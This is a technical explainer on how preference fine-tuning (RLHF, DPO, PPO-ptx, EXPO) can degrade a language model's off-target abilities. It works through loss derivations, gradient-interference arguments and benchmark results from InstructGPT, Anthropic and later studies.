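# Loss of other abilities when language and multimodal models are fine-tuned on preferences

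## How preference fine-tuning works and how lost abilities are measured

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of language models. Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and adjust the model's weights so that it favours answers like the better one. Because the model uses the same weights for all its tasks, training on pairs about polite conversation can change how well it does arithmetic, translates or answers questions about a picture, even if none of the pairs involved those tasks. Researchers have reported losses of other abilities since 2022, along with cases where those abilities were unchanged and a few where they improved.

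### From pretraining to preference pairs

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. These products are tiny, so researchers work with their logarithms. A short paragraph might have a log-probability of −40.

Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate given answers. Preference data is practical because good answers are expensive to write, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better.

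A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In the standard recipe, the SFT model writes both answers and a human labeller picks one. Pairs are on-policy if the model in training wrote the answers, and off-policy if other models or people did. Before training starts, developers copy the model and keep one copy frozen as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They train the other, $\pi_\theta$, which papers often call the policy.

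### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The older way to use the pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons, which supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a person choosing one answer over another depends on the difference in scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

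Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. However, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human choices can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no single score per answer can reproduce.

Developers then fit a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. Finally the trained model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes up the following quantity:

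$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term penalizes the trained model for drifting away from the reference model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the trained model writes. If only two answers existed, and the reference model gave them 50% each while the trained model gave them 80% and 20%, the divergence would be $0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.2\ln 0.4 \approx 0.19$. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized.

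Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty on moving away from the starting model. It keeps the model near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Neither reason is about protecting other abilities, such as arithmetic.

### Direct preference optimisation

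The same paper introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation is short. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises the RLHF objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

It is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. What remains is a loss that anyone can compute from log-probabilities:

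$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta m)\big], \qquad m = d_w - d_l$$

Here $d_w$ is the trained model's log-probability for the chosen answer minus the reference model's, and $d_l$ is the same difference for the rejected answer.

The preference margin $m$ is how much more the trained model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does.

This example uses one preference pair with made-up numbers and $\beta = 0.1$. The reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected answer −40, so it rates the rejected answer as more likely. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. Some steps later the trained model gives −41 and −44. The chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 1 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 4, so the margin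 is 5 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same margin would give a loss of 0.079. A larger $\beta$ therefore ties the trained model more closely to the reference model, because a smaller departure is enough to make the loss low.

In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert writes this loss in four lines of code and points out that it depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer had fallen by 2 and the rejected one by 7, the loss would be the same 0.474. Training can therefore lower the loss while making the chosen answer less probable, which is called likelihood displacement.

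Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,(g_w - g_l)$$

where $g_w$ is the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and $g_l$ that of the rejected answer's.

One term in the bracket pushes the probability of the chosen answer up, and the other pushes the probability of the rejected answer down. The factor in front, $\sigma(-\beta m)$, sets the strength of both pushes. In the example it falls from 0.5 to 0.38 as the margin grows to 5, so pairs the model has already learned count for less. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

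### Why training on one prompt changes answers to another

Consider an off-target task, meaning one that the pairs do not cover and that the reference model could already do. Let $x'$ be a prompt from it, say a sum, and $y'$ the right answer. Write $g'$ for the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')$, the direction in weight space that would make the right answer more probable. If a training step with learning rate $\eta$ raises the log-probability of some other answer, whose gradient is $g$, then to first order

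$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\,\langle g', g\rangle$$

The inner product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the unrelated training helped with the arithmetic problem, and if it is negative, the training hurt. The answer is unaffected only when the total is zero, which nothing in the training ensures.

Putting the DPO gradient into this formula gives a change of $\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,(\langle g', g_w\rangle - \langle g', g_l\rangle)$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients for the chosen and rejected answers. A toy model with two weights shows how this change can be negative. Let $g' = (1, 0)$, $g_w = (0.2, 1)$ and $g_l = (0.5, -1)$. Making the chosen answer more likely helps the sum by 0.2, but making the rejected answer less likely hurts it by 0.5, for a net effect of −0.3. Imitating the chosen answer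 alone would have helped slightly. The effect of each step is tiny, but it can add up over the many steps of training.

The formula is an approximation for small updates. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) uses a closely related formula to predict which way an update will move a model, and notes that two standard practices, low learning rates and gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update), help control the error. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) derives the same result for models that take images as well as text. Ren and Sutherland's more detailed version splits the effect into factors, one of which measures how strongly the weights couple the two prompts. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), computing that factor directly is infeasible for a model with 7 billion parameters. The theory is therefore easier to use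 for explaining interference than for predicting it.

Some experimental support comes from training without preference pairs. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to reassemble pictures cut into nine shuffled patches. The model solved none of these puzzles before training. SFT on the answers alone raised its accuracy to 80% in 400 steps, but its score at locating a described object in an image (the RefCOCO benchmark) fell from 90.0 to 32.9. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check of the answers took 27,360 steps to reach 75%, but the RefCOCO score fell only to 89.4. When they used the correct solutions the model had written during reinforcement learning as SFT data, SFT reached 81% on the puzzles and the RefCOCO score fell only to 81.4.

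Much of the damage, then, came from the training text rather than the algorithm. In the formula's terms, Zhang and colleagues measured a much stronger coupling between the bare-answer data and the older tasks. They also argue that training on text to which the model already assigns a fair probability changes the model in a direction more compatible with what it knows. Their argument relies partly on the symmetry of the inner product (training on A affects B exactly as much as training on B affects A), but symmetry doesn't show whether the effect helps or harms, so the swap of training data is better evidence.

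The KL penalty protects other abilities only indirectly, because developers compute it on the training prompts. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) writes it as an average over those prompts, as does the objective above. No term compares the fine-tuned model with the reference model on sums or translations unless the preference data includes such prompts. The penalty affects other prompts only through the same inner products as the rest of the objective. DPO constrains the model even less, because it never computes the divergence during training. According to Raheja and Pochhi, its constraint applies at the optimal solution and not on the way there.

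### Measuring the loss

Collateral degradation is a fall in performance on off-target tasks caused by preference fine-tuning. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, give a simple way to measure it. Choose $K$ benchmarks disjoint from the preference data, average the scores of each model, and subtract:

$$F = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k(\pi_\theta)$$

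A positive $F$ is a loss. It is reported with the gain $R$, the rise in preference accuracy on held-out pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher log-probability. A low $F$ is hard to interpret without $R$, because a model that learned nothing would have an $F$ of zero.

One of their runs, which used plain DPO, is a good worked example. It used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the reference model and trained for three passes over 43,835 pairs about helpfulness from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, with $\beta = 0.1$.

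| Measure | What it tests | Reference model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 68.78 | 66.22 | −2.56 |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 80.55 | 70.68 | −9.87 |
| ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 83.62 | 81.57 | −2.05 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 66.46 | 62.80 | −3.66 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 84.91 | 76.27 | −8.64 |
| Average of the five | | 76.86 | 71.51 | −5.35 |
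| Held-out preference pairs | | 61.64 | 65.40 | +3.76 |

$F$ is 5.35 points and $R$ is 3.76. Subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful net loss, because there is no basis for treating a point of preference accuracy as equivalent to a point of school mathematics. The fall is also uneven across benchmarks, with instruction-following and mathematics accounting for about 70% of the total. The drop on HumanEval is only six programs out of 164, which could be due to chance, and a statistical test would be needed to tell whether the change is real.

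The loss also depends on the model. With the same recipe, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 2.31 points for a similar gain of 3.33, and its ARC-Challenge score did not change. Kim and colleagues also varied $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.5. The indirect protection had some effect, since larger values generally preserved more of the general abilities.

### Changes that are easy to mistake for collateral degradation

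Preference fine-tuning is sometimes meant to stop a model from answering certain questions. If the preference pairs reward refusing to help with burglary, a model that stops explaining how to break into a house is behaving as its developers intended, and a benchmark that scores the refusal as an error is measuring the wrong thing. If the model also stops explaining how a lock works in a physics quiz, that is collateral degradation. An average score can't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to read the answers.

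Over-optimisation makes a model worse at what preference training was meant to improve. Raheja and Pochhi describe how, as the trained model drifts further from the reference model, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers peaks and then declines. This happens because the reward model is imperfect, and the damage appears on the prompts that the training covered. Over-optimisation and the loss of other abilities, such as arithmetic, can each occur without the other.

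Losses from SFT should also be measured separately. In the jigsaw experiment, a vision model lost 57 points on RefCOCO without any training on preference pairs. Anyone who compares a pretrained model with the finished chat assistant will attribute such losses to preference training. The right baseline is the model immediately before preference training. A low baseline score can still be misleading. The bare-answer SFT run of Zhang and colleagues also lowered the model's score on MMStar from 62.8 to 0.0. MMStar is a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score above zero, so at least part of that drop must come from answers in the wrong format.

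### The phrase "alignment tax"

Much of the literature uses "alignment tax" for all of these losses. The usual citation is Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, but the phrase is older. Wiktionary traces it to an August 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The EA Forum's page on the term still uses it broadly, for any additional cost of making an AI system aligned.

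Askell and colleagues measured the "alignment tax" on language models, though without preference training. They either put a prompt of fourteen example conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before the task or trained the model to behave as if the prompt were there. On two Python coding tests, the prompt made small models markedly worse but made models of 13 and 52 billion parameters better, which is why their heading reads "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". On Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, models of every size did slightly worse. They warned that heavier interventions might still reduce performance. Three months later, the InstructGPT paper applied the phrase to RLHF and argued that a tax matters in practice because it gives people an incentive to use more capable but unaligned models.

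## InstructGPT: falling scores on public benchmarks and the return of pretraining data

OpenAI made the InstructGPT models by fine-tuning GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that the new models were much better at what customers asked for but worse at several things GPT-3 could already do, such as translating French and answering questions about a passage. They also reported a remedy that recovered many of the lost benchmark points.

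### How OpenAI trained the models

OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the SFT stage and then ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 preference pairs. A single 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs scored answers for all three sizes.

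The reinforcement learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes an answer's tokens more probable if the reward model's score was better than expected and less probable if it was worse. Within one update, PPO does not reward moving a token's probability more than 20% from its starting value. This keeps each update small, but many small updates can still add up to a large change in the model, so the objective also included the usual KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.02$.

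Most of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, and over 96% of the data was in English. Nearly half of the prompts were requests for open-ended writing. Only 2.6% were questions about a supplied text, and translation was too rare to have its own category. On prompts like these, labellers preferred the final 175B model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

### Which scores fell

The table gives the 175B models' scores on five benchmarks where scores fell under plain PPO. Zero-shot prompts contained only the task, and few-shot prompts also contained solved examples. HellaSwag is scored by accuracy, the three reading tests by F1 (word overlap with the expected answer), and translation by BLEU (overlap with a human translation). All scores range from 0 to 100.

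| Benchmark | Setting | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (commonsense completion) | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
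| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | zero-shot | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| | few-shot | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English | zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| | few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Plain PPO lowered the model's score by about 18 points on few-shot SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. These test sets are large (SQuADv2 has 11,873 questions), so chance is not a plausible explanation for the drops. The few-shot score on WSC, where the model names the noun that a pronoun refers to, also fell from 79.8 to 65.4, but the size of that drop is much less certain because WSC has only 104 questions. But few-shot accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) rose from 61.4 to 71.1, and sentiment classification was unchanged.

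Comparing with GPT-3 does not show how much of this is collateral degradation, because the comparison also counts any losses from SFT. The SFT column is an imperfect baseline too, because it shows a model trained for 16 passes over the example answers. PPO started from a different model, trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in, and the paper does not list that model's scores. Judging roughly from the SFT column, most of the loss in translation and SQuADv2 probably came during PPO.

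On DROP, by contrast, the SFT model lost almost 12 points zero-shot but scored slightly above GPT-3 when the prompt included four worked passages. The zero-shot loss was probably due to the form of the answers, since a few examples would be unlikely to restore a lost skill. If the expected answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44", it is right, but counting every word gives an F1 of only 40. After PPO, the model scored 7.5 points below GPT-3 even with the examples, so wordiness that examples can correct does not explain the whole fall.

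### Mixing pretraining text back in

The remedy was to keep training on GPT-3's original data during reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues called this version PPO-ptx, and it is the one they released as InstructGPT. It maximises

$$J_{\text{RLHF}} + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

The first term, $J_{\text{RLHF}}$, is the ordinary RLHF objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty. The second is the next-token training objective, where $z$ is a piece of pretraining text. $\gamma$ is 0 in plain PPO and 27.8 in PPO-ptx. For each small batch, the training program computes the PPO and pretraining gradients separately, multiplies the pretraining gradient by 27.8 and adds the two.

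The amount of pretraining text also mattered. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for each answer the model wrote, about two million in total, which doubled the training time. With four per answer, the model often got worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on. Early tests with 32 gave better human ratings but took several times as long.

The inner-product formula for interference suggests why this works. Web text contains translations, passages followed by questions, and ordinary stories, so training on it should move the weights in directions that make correct answers on those tasks more probable. This would offset some of the harmful change from the preference data. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure the gradients, so this explanation is an interpretation.

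With examples in the prompt, the 175B PPO-ptx model matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2, beat it on HellaSwag and QuAC, and recovered about three quarters of the loss on DROP and translation. Zero-shot, it recovered 16 of the 21 points lost on SQuADv2, 10 of 15 on translation and only 2 of 14 on DROP. If the zero-shot DROP loss comes mostly from how the model phrases its answers, the small recovery there makes sense, since the labellers' preferences were still shaping the phrasing.

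Labellers liked the PPO-ptx models about as much as the plain PPO ones, but the PPO-ptx models scored lower on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The 1.3B GPT-3 answered 31% of the questions truthfully, plain PPO raised that to 55%, and PPO-ptx brought it back down to 30%. At 175B the figures were 28%, 76% and 71%, so the large model kept most of its gain. Pretraining text moves a model back towards its old behaviour, even where preference training had improved it.

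The protection also wore off with longer training. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3B model for 512,000 answers instead of the usual 256,000, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

### Why a larger KL coefficient did worse

Increasing the existing KL penalty, a simpler fix, worked less well than adding pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues tried it on the 1.3B model with $\gamma$ set to 0, raising $\beta$ as far as 2.0, a hundred times its normal value. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts dropped significantly. With pretraining text, values of $\gamma$ of 20 or more restored scores on both benchmarks and reduced the reward only slightly.

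The choice of reference model does not seem to explain these results. In the sweep, the penalty tied the trained model to the original GPT-3 model. A penalty tied to the SFT model could not restore what SFT itself had lost, but Ouyang and colleagues report similar results with either reference.

The better explanation is that the KL penalty applies only to customers' prompts, where the developers want the model to change. A larger $\beta$ therefore directly suppresses the intended improvement, while any protection for French translation is indirect. The pretraining term acts on other text, so it leaves the model freer to change its answers to customers. The KL penalty was still useful, since human ratings of PPO-ptx models were best at a $\beta$ of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

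### Anthropic's large models gained

A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much better result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They asked whether alignment training compromises a large model's capabilities and answered with "an almost-categorical no". They trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on crowdworkers' choices between pairs of answers in open-ended conversations. They also used PPO, but without mixing in any pretraining text.

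Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks covering general knowledge, science questions, commonsense and trivia. The small models scored lower after RLHF. The 13B and 52B models improved zero-shot, except on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, and their few-shot accuracy stayed level. Models fine-tuned on Python code showed the same pattern on HumanEval, although the preference data contained hardly any code. They put the line between losses and gains at roughly 10 billion parameters and suggested that larger models are less prone to forgetting.

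Part of the gain probably came from the large models recognising what kind of answer was expected. A plain language model given a bare question may not treat it as a question, and solved examples remove that handicap. That would explain why the improvement appeared zero-shot and vanished few-shot. The coding result supports this explanation, since giving the code model before RLHF a helpful-assistant prompt with a couple of coding examples raised its score slightly more than RLHF did.

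### Does model size explain the difference?

In Anthropic's experiment, almost all the preference pairs contained answers written by 52B models, so the data was close to on-policy for the largest model and far from it for the smallest. Bai and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the small models' losses. They also had more trouble keeping small models stable during training.

OpenAI's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that size alone prevents these losses. Its largest model had more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's, yet with plain PPO it lost more than OpenAI's smaller models on all five few-shot benchmarks in the table. On translation, the losses were 9.7 points at 1.3B, 5.5 at 6B and 13.4 at 175B. The 175B model may have been less well tuned, because OpenAI could try only two learning rates on it.

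The choice of tests probably matters a lot. Five of Anthropic's seven benchmarks are multiple-choice, and none of the seven involves translation or finding an answer in a long passage. OpenAI's worst losses were all on tasks where the model had to write the answer itself. On OpenAI's multiple-choice tests, the few-shot changes at 175B were −3 points for HellaSwag, 0 for sentiment and +10 for RTE. If Anthropic had tested French translation, its large models might have lost points too.

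Test format can also have the opposite effect. Bai and colleagues warn that RLHF narrows the range of text a model is likely to write, so a rigidly formatted test may offer only answers worded in ways the model would never use. They also found that listing the options in the prompt helped large models and hurt small ones, which exaggerates the contrast between sizes.

Test selection does not fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because they also differ on HellaSwag, the one general-ability benchmark the studies share. Zero-shot accuracy fell by almost 4 points in OpenAI's 175B model under plain PPO but rose in Anthropic's large models. The starting points may have contributed. OpenAI began from models trained on contractors' answers, while Anthropic began from models trained to behave as if they had read a prompt of example conversations. Half of the text in that training was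 pretraining data. The KL penalty is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic's coefficient was only 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's, and Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

RLHF also made Anthropic's large models worse at predicting the text of answers from the programming site Stack Overflow, though better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones. A benchmark average would not show this decline in next-token prediction, the ability that OpenAI's pretraining term directly preserves.

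Both recipes are now mostly of historical interest because developers of open models have largely moved from PPO to DPO and to rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on the best-scoring of several answers it has written. Many of them could not have copied PPO-ptx anyway, because the pretraining data of their starting models is often not public. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested replaying pretraining text on OpenLLaMA-3B, whose data is open, and found that it did worse on two of three benchmarks than averaging the weights from before and after RLHF. They replayed at most four times as much text as they used for RLHF, about 0.01% of the pretraining data. OpenAI had found a ratio of four too low in its own runs, so the test may understate what replay can do for a developer with the data and compute to replay more.

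## A two-prompt problem: why DPO changes answers that were already right

In the InstructGPT runs, a stronger KL penalty limited the intended improvement without fully restoring the lost benchmark scores. DPO's loss creates a similar conflict, even on prompts that the preference pairs cover. Hu and colleagues proved that DPO and several related methods cannot improve a model where it is weak without also changing some answers that were already ideal. They designed two replacement losses that avoid this, called EXPO (explicit preference optimisation).

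### The theorem

We can divide the prompts in the preference data into good prompts, where the reference model already gives every answer its ideal probability, and bad prompts, where its probabilities are far from ideal. The ideal model $\pi^*$ matches people's preferences in proportion, so if two thirds of people prefer answer A to answer B, it writes A twice as often as B. Training should keep the model's probabilities unchanged on the good prompts and move them towards $\pi^*$ on the bad ones.

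Hu and colleagues consider every loss that has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\psi\big(\mu(\rho_w) - \mu(\rho_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the trained model's probability for the chosen answer divided by the reference model's, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The function $\mu$ is increasing, and $\psi$ is quasi-convex, meaning that it has at most one valley. The difference inside $\psi$ shows how far the trained model has moved towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. It is zero when the trained model equals the reference model. Different choices of $\mu$ and $\psi$ give different methods:

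| Method | $\mu$ | $\psi(u)$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | logarithm | $-\log \sigma(\beta u)$ |
| IPO | logarithm | $\big(u - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ |
| f-DPO | $f'$ | $-\log \sigma(\beta u)$ |

IPO (identity preference optimisation) aims for a fixed preference margin instead of rewarding ever larger ones. f-DPO can replace the KL divergence underlying DPO with another f-divergence. Here $f'$ is the derivative of the function that defines the chosen divergence. With the KL divergence, f-DPO is the same as DPO.

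Theorem 3.1 shows that, for the whole family, if the model that minimises the loss is closer to $\pi^*$ on the bad prompts than the reference model was, it no longer equals $\pi^*$ on the good prompts. The formal version assumes that each prompt has a single pair of answers, that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that neither answer wins every time. At least one good prompt and one bad prompt must also have the same split of preferences, say 2 to 1.

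The proof is short. Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the first answer, and let $u$ be the difference inside $\psi$ when that answer is the chosen one. The expected loss on the prompt is then

$$p\,\psi(u) + (1-p)\,\psi(-u)$$

This expression depends on $p$ and $u$ but not on whether the reference model was right, so a good prompt and a bad prompt with the same $p$ have the same best value of $u$. Preserving performance on the good prompt requires $u$ to be exactly zero, which would leave performance on the bad prompt unimproved.

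An earlier version of the theorem appears in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024). The problem in both versions is that these losses measure how far the model has moved from the reference model rather than how far it is from the ideal one.

### A worked example

Suppose people prefer A to B by 2:1, and the reference model also gives A twice the probability of B, so it already matches people's preferences. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 2:1 preference means that A's reward is $\ln 2$ higher than B's. The closed-form optimum that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO multiplies the reference model's odds by $\exp(\ln 2/\beta) = 2^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is $2^{10} = 1024$, so the odds go from 2:1 to 2048:1. If A and B are the only answers, A's probability rises from 67% to 99.95%.

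This change lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 at the start to 0.637 at odds of 2048 to 1, the lowest value possible when a third of the labels go to B.

On a second, bad prompt, people again prefer A by 2 to 1, but the reference model is twice as likely to produce B as A. DPO multiplies the model's odds of A over B by the same factor as before.

| $\beta$ | Factor | Good prompt, A to B | Bad prompt, A to B |
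|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1024 | 2048 to 1 | 512 to 1 |
| Ideal | – | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, DPO gets the odds on the bad prompt exactly right but moves those on the good prompt from 2:1 to 8:1. No value of $\beta$ gets both right. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, DPO overshoots so far on the bad prompt that A's probability (99.8%) is barely closer to the ideal 67% than the original 33% was. IPO changes the odds less at the same nominal $\beta$. With these preferences its best margin is $1/(6\beta)$, which at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds by about 5.3 and takes the good prompt to roughly 11:1.

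The same fixed factor can also be too small. If the reference model preferred B by 10 to 1, DPO with $\beta = 0.5$ would still leave B ahead by 2.5 to 1 when its loss is lowest. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this failure in general in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They conclude that DPO optimises a model's advantage over its reference model rather than agreement with people's preferences, and they add a constraint that makes the chosen answer more likely than the rejected one.

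Many real datasets contain only one label per prompt, so the observed preference is 100%, not the 67% in the example, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows towards infinity. Hu and colleagues point out that the loss then has the same minimum whatever the reference model and the value of $\beta$. In practice $\beta$ does matter, as the runs by Kim and colleagues showed, because developers stop training long before the minimum. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies how such limits on training change what DPO can be said to optimise. The 2048-to-1 figure is the ratio at the minimum of the loss in the example, and a real run may stop well short of it.

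### The two-prompt experiment

Hu and colleagues tested the theorem on a tiny model with one good prompt, one bad prompt and three possible answers to each. They trained it to convergence with DPO, IPO, f-DPO and EXPO over a wide range of $\beta$. The table below gives their ideal and reference probabilities. The last column shows DPO's closed-form optimum for these numbers at $\beta = 1$.

| Prompt | Answer | Ideal | Reference model | DPO optimum |
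|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | first | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| | second | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| | third | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Bad | first | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| | second | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| | third | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

On the good prompt, DPO, IPO and f-DPO moved further from the ideal as $\beta$ fell. EXPO stayed at the ideal at every setting and also improved performance on the bad prompt.

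The older methods did badly here for a second reason, which the theorem does not cover. On the bad prompt, people like the first and third answers equally, so DPO multiplies the probabilities of both by the same factor. The reference model wrongly writes the first answer three times as often as the third, and that ratio stays the same at any $\beta$. IPO and f-DPO can't correct this mistake either. At their optima, these methods therefore make the answers to the good prompt worse without bringing those to the bad prompt any closer to the ideal. A bad prompt on which people clearly preferred one of the misjudged answers to the other would have been a fairer test of the trade-off.

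### How the EXPO losses avoid the problem

The first EXPO loss has two separate terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\!\left[\log\!\left(1 + \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term fits the model to the preference pairs. It is the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$ and the reference probabilities removed. If two thirds of the labels favour A over B, this term is lowest when the model gives A twice the probability of B, whatever probabilities it started with.

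The second term keeps the model close to the reference model and does not depend on the preferences. It is a KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF, so it averages over answers that the reference model generates. Apart from a constant, it equals the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over those answers. A developer can therefore generate the reference model's answers to a set of prompts once, save them, and train the new model to keep them probable.

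Those answers need no labels, so the prompts can come from outside the preference data. A developer could add arithmetic problems to preserve arithmetic, or French sentences to preserve translation. This would constrain the model directly on the tasks at risk, which the usual KL penalty does not do. Hu and colleagues mention that the term can use unlabelled answers but did not test it on off-target tasks.

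With only two possible answers, the best probability for A has a simple form:

$$\pi_\theta(A) = \frac{p + \lambda\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{1 + \lambda}$$

where $p$ is the share of people who prefer A. On the good prompt from the worked example, both $p$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)$ are 2/3, so the answer is 2/3 whatever $\lambda$ is. The two terms agree and neither pulls the model away. On the bad prompt, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)$ is 1/3, and $\lambda = 0.1$ gives A a probability of 0.64, or odds of 1.75 to 1. A smaller $\lambda$ brings this closer to the ideal without affecting the good prompt.

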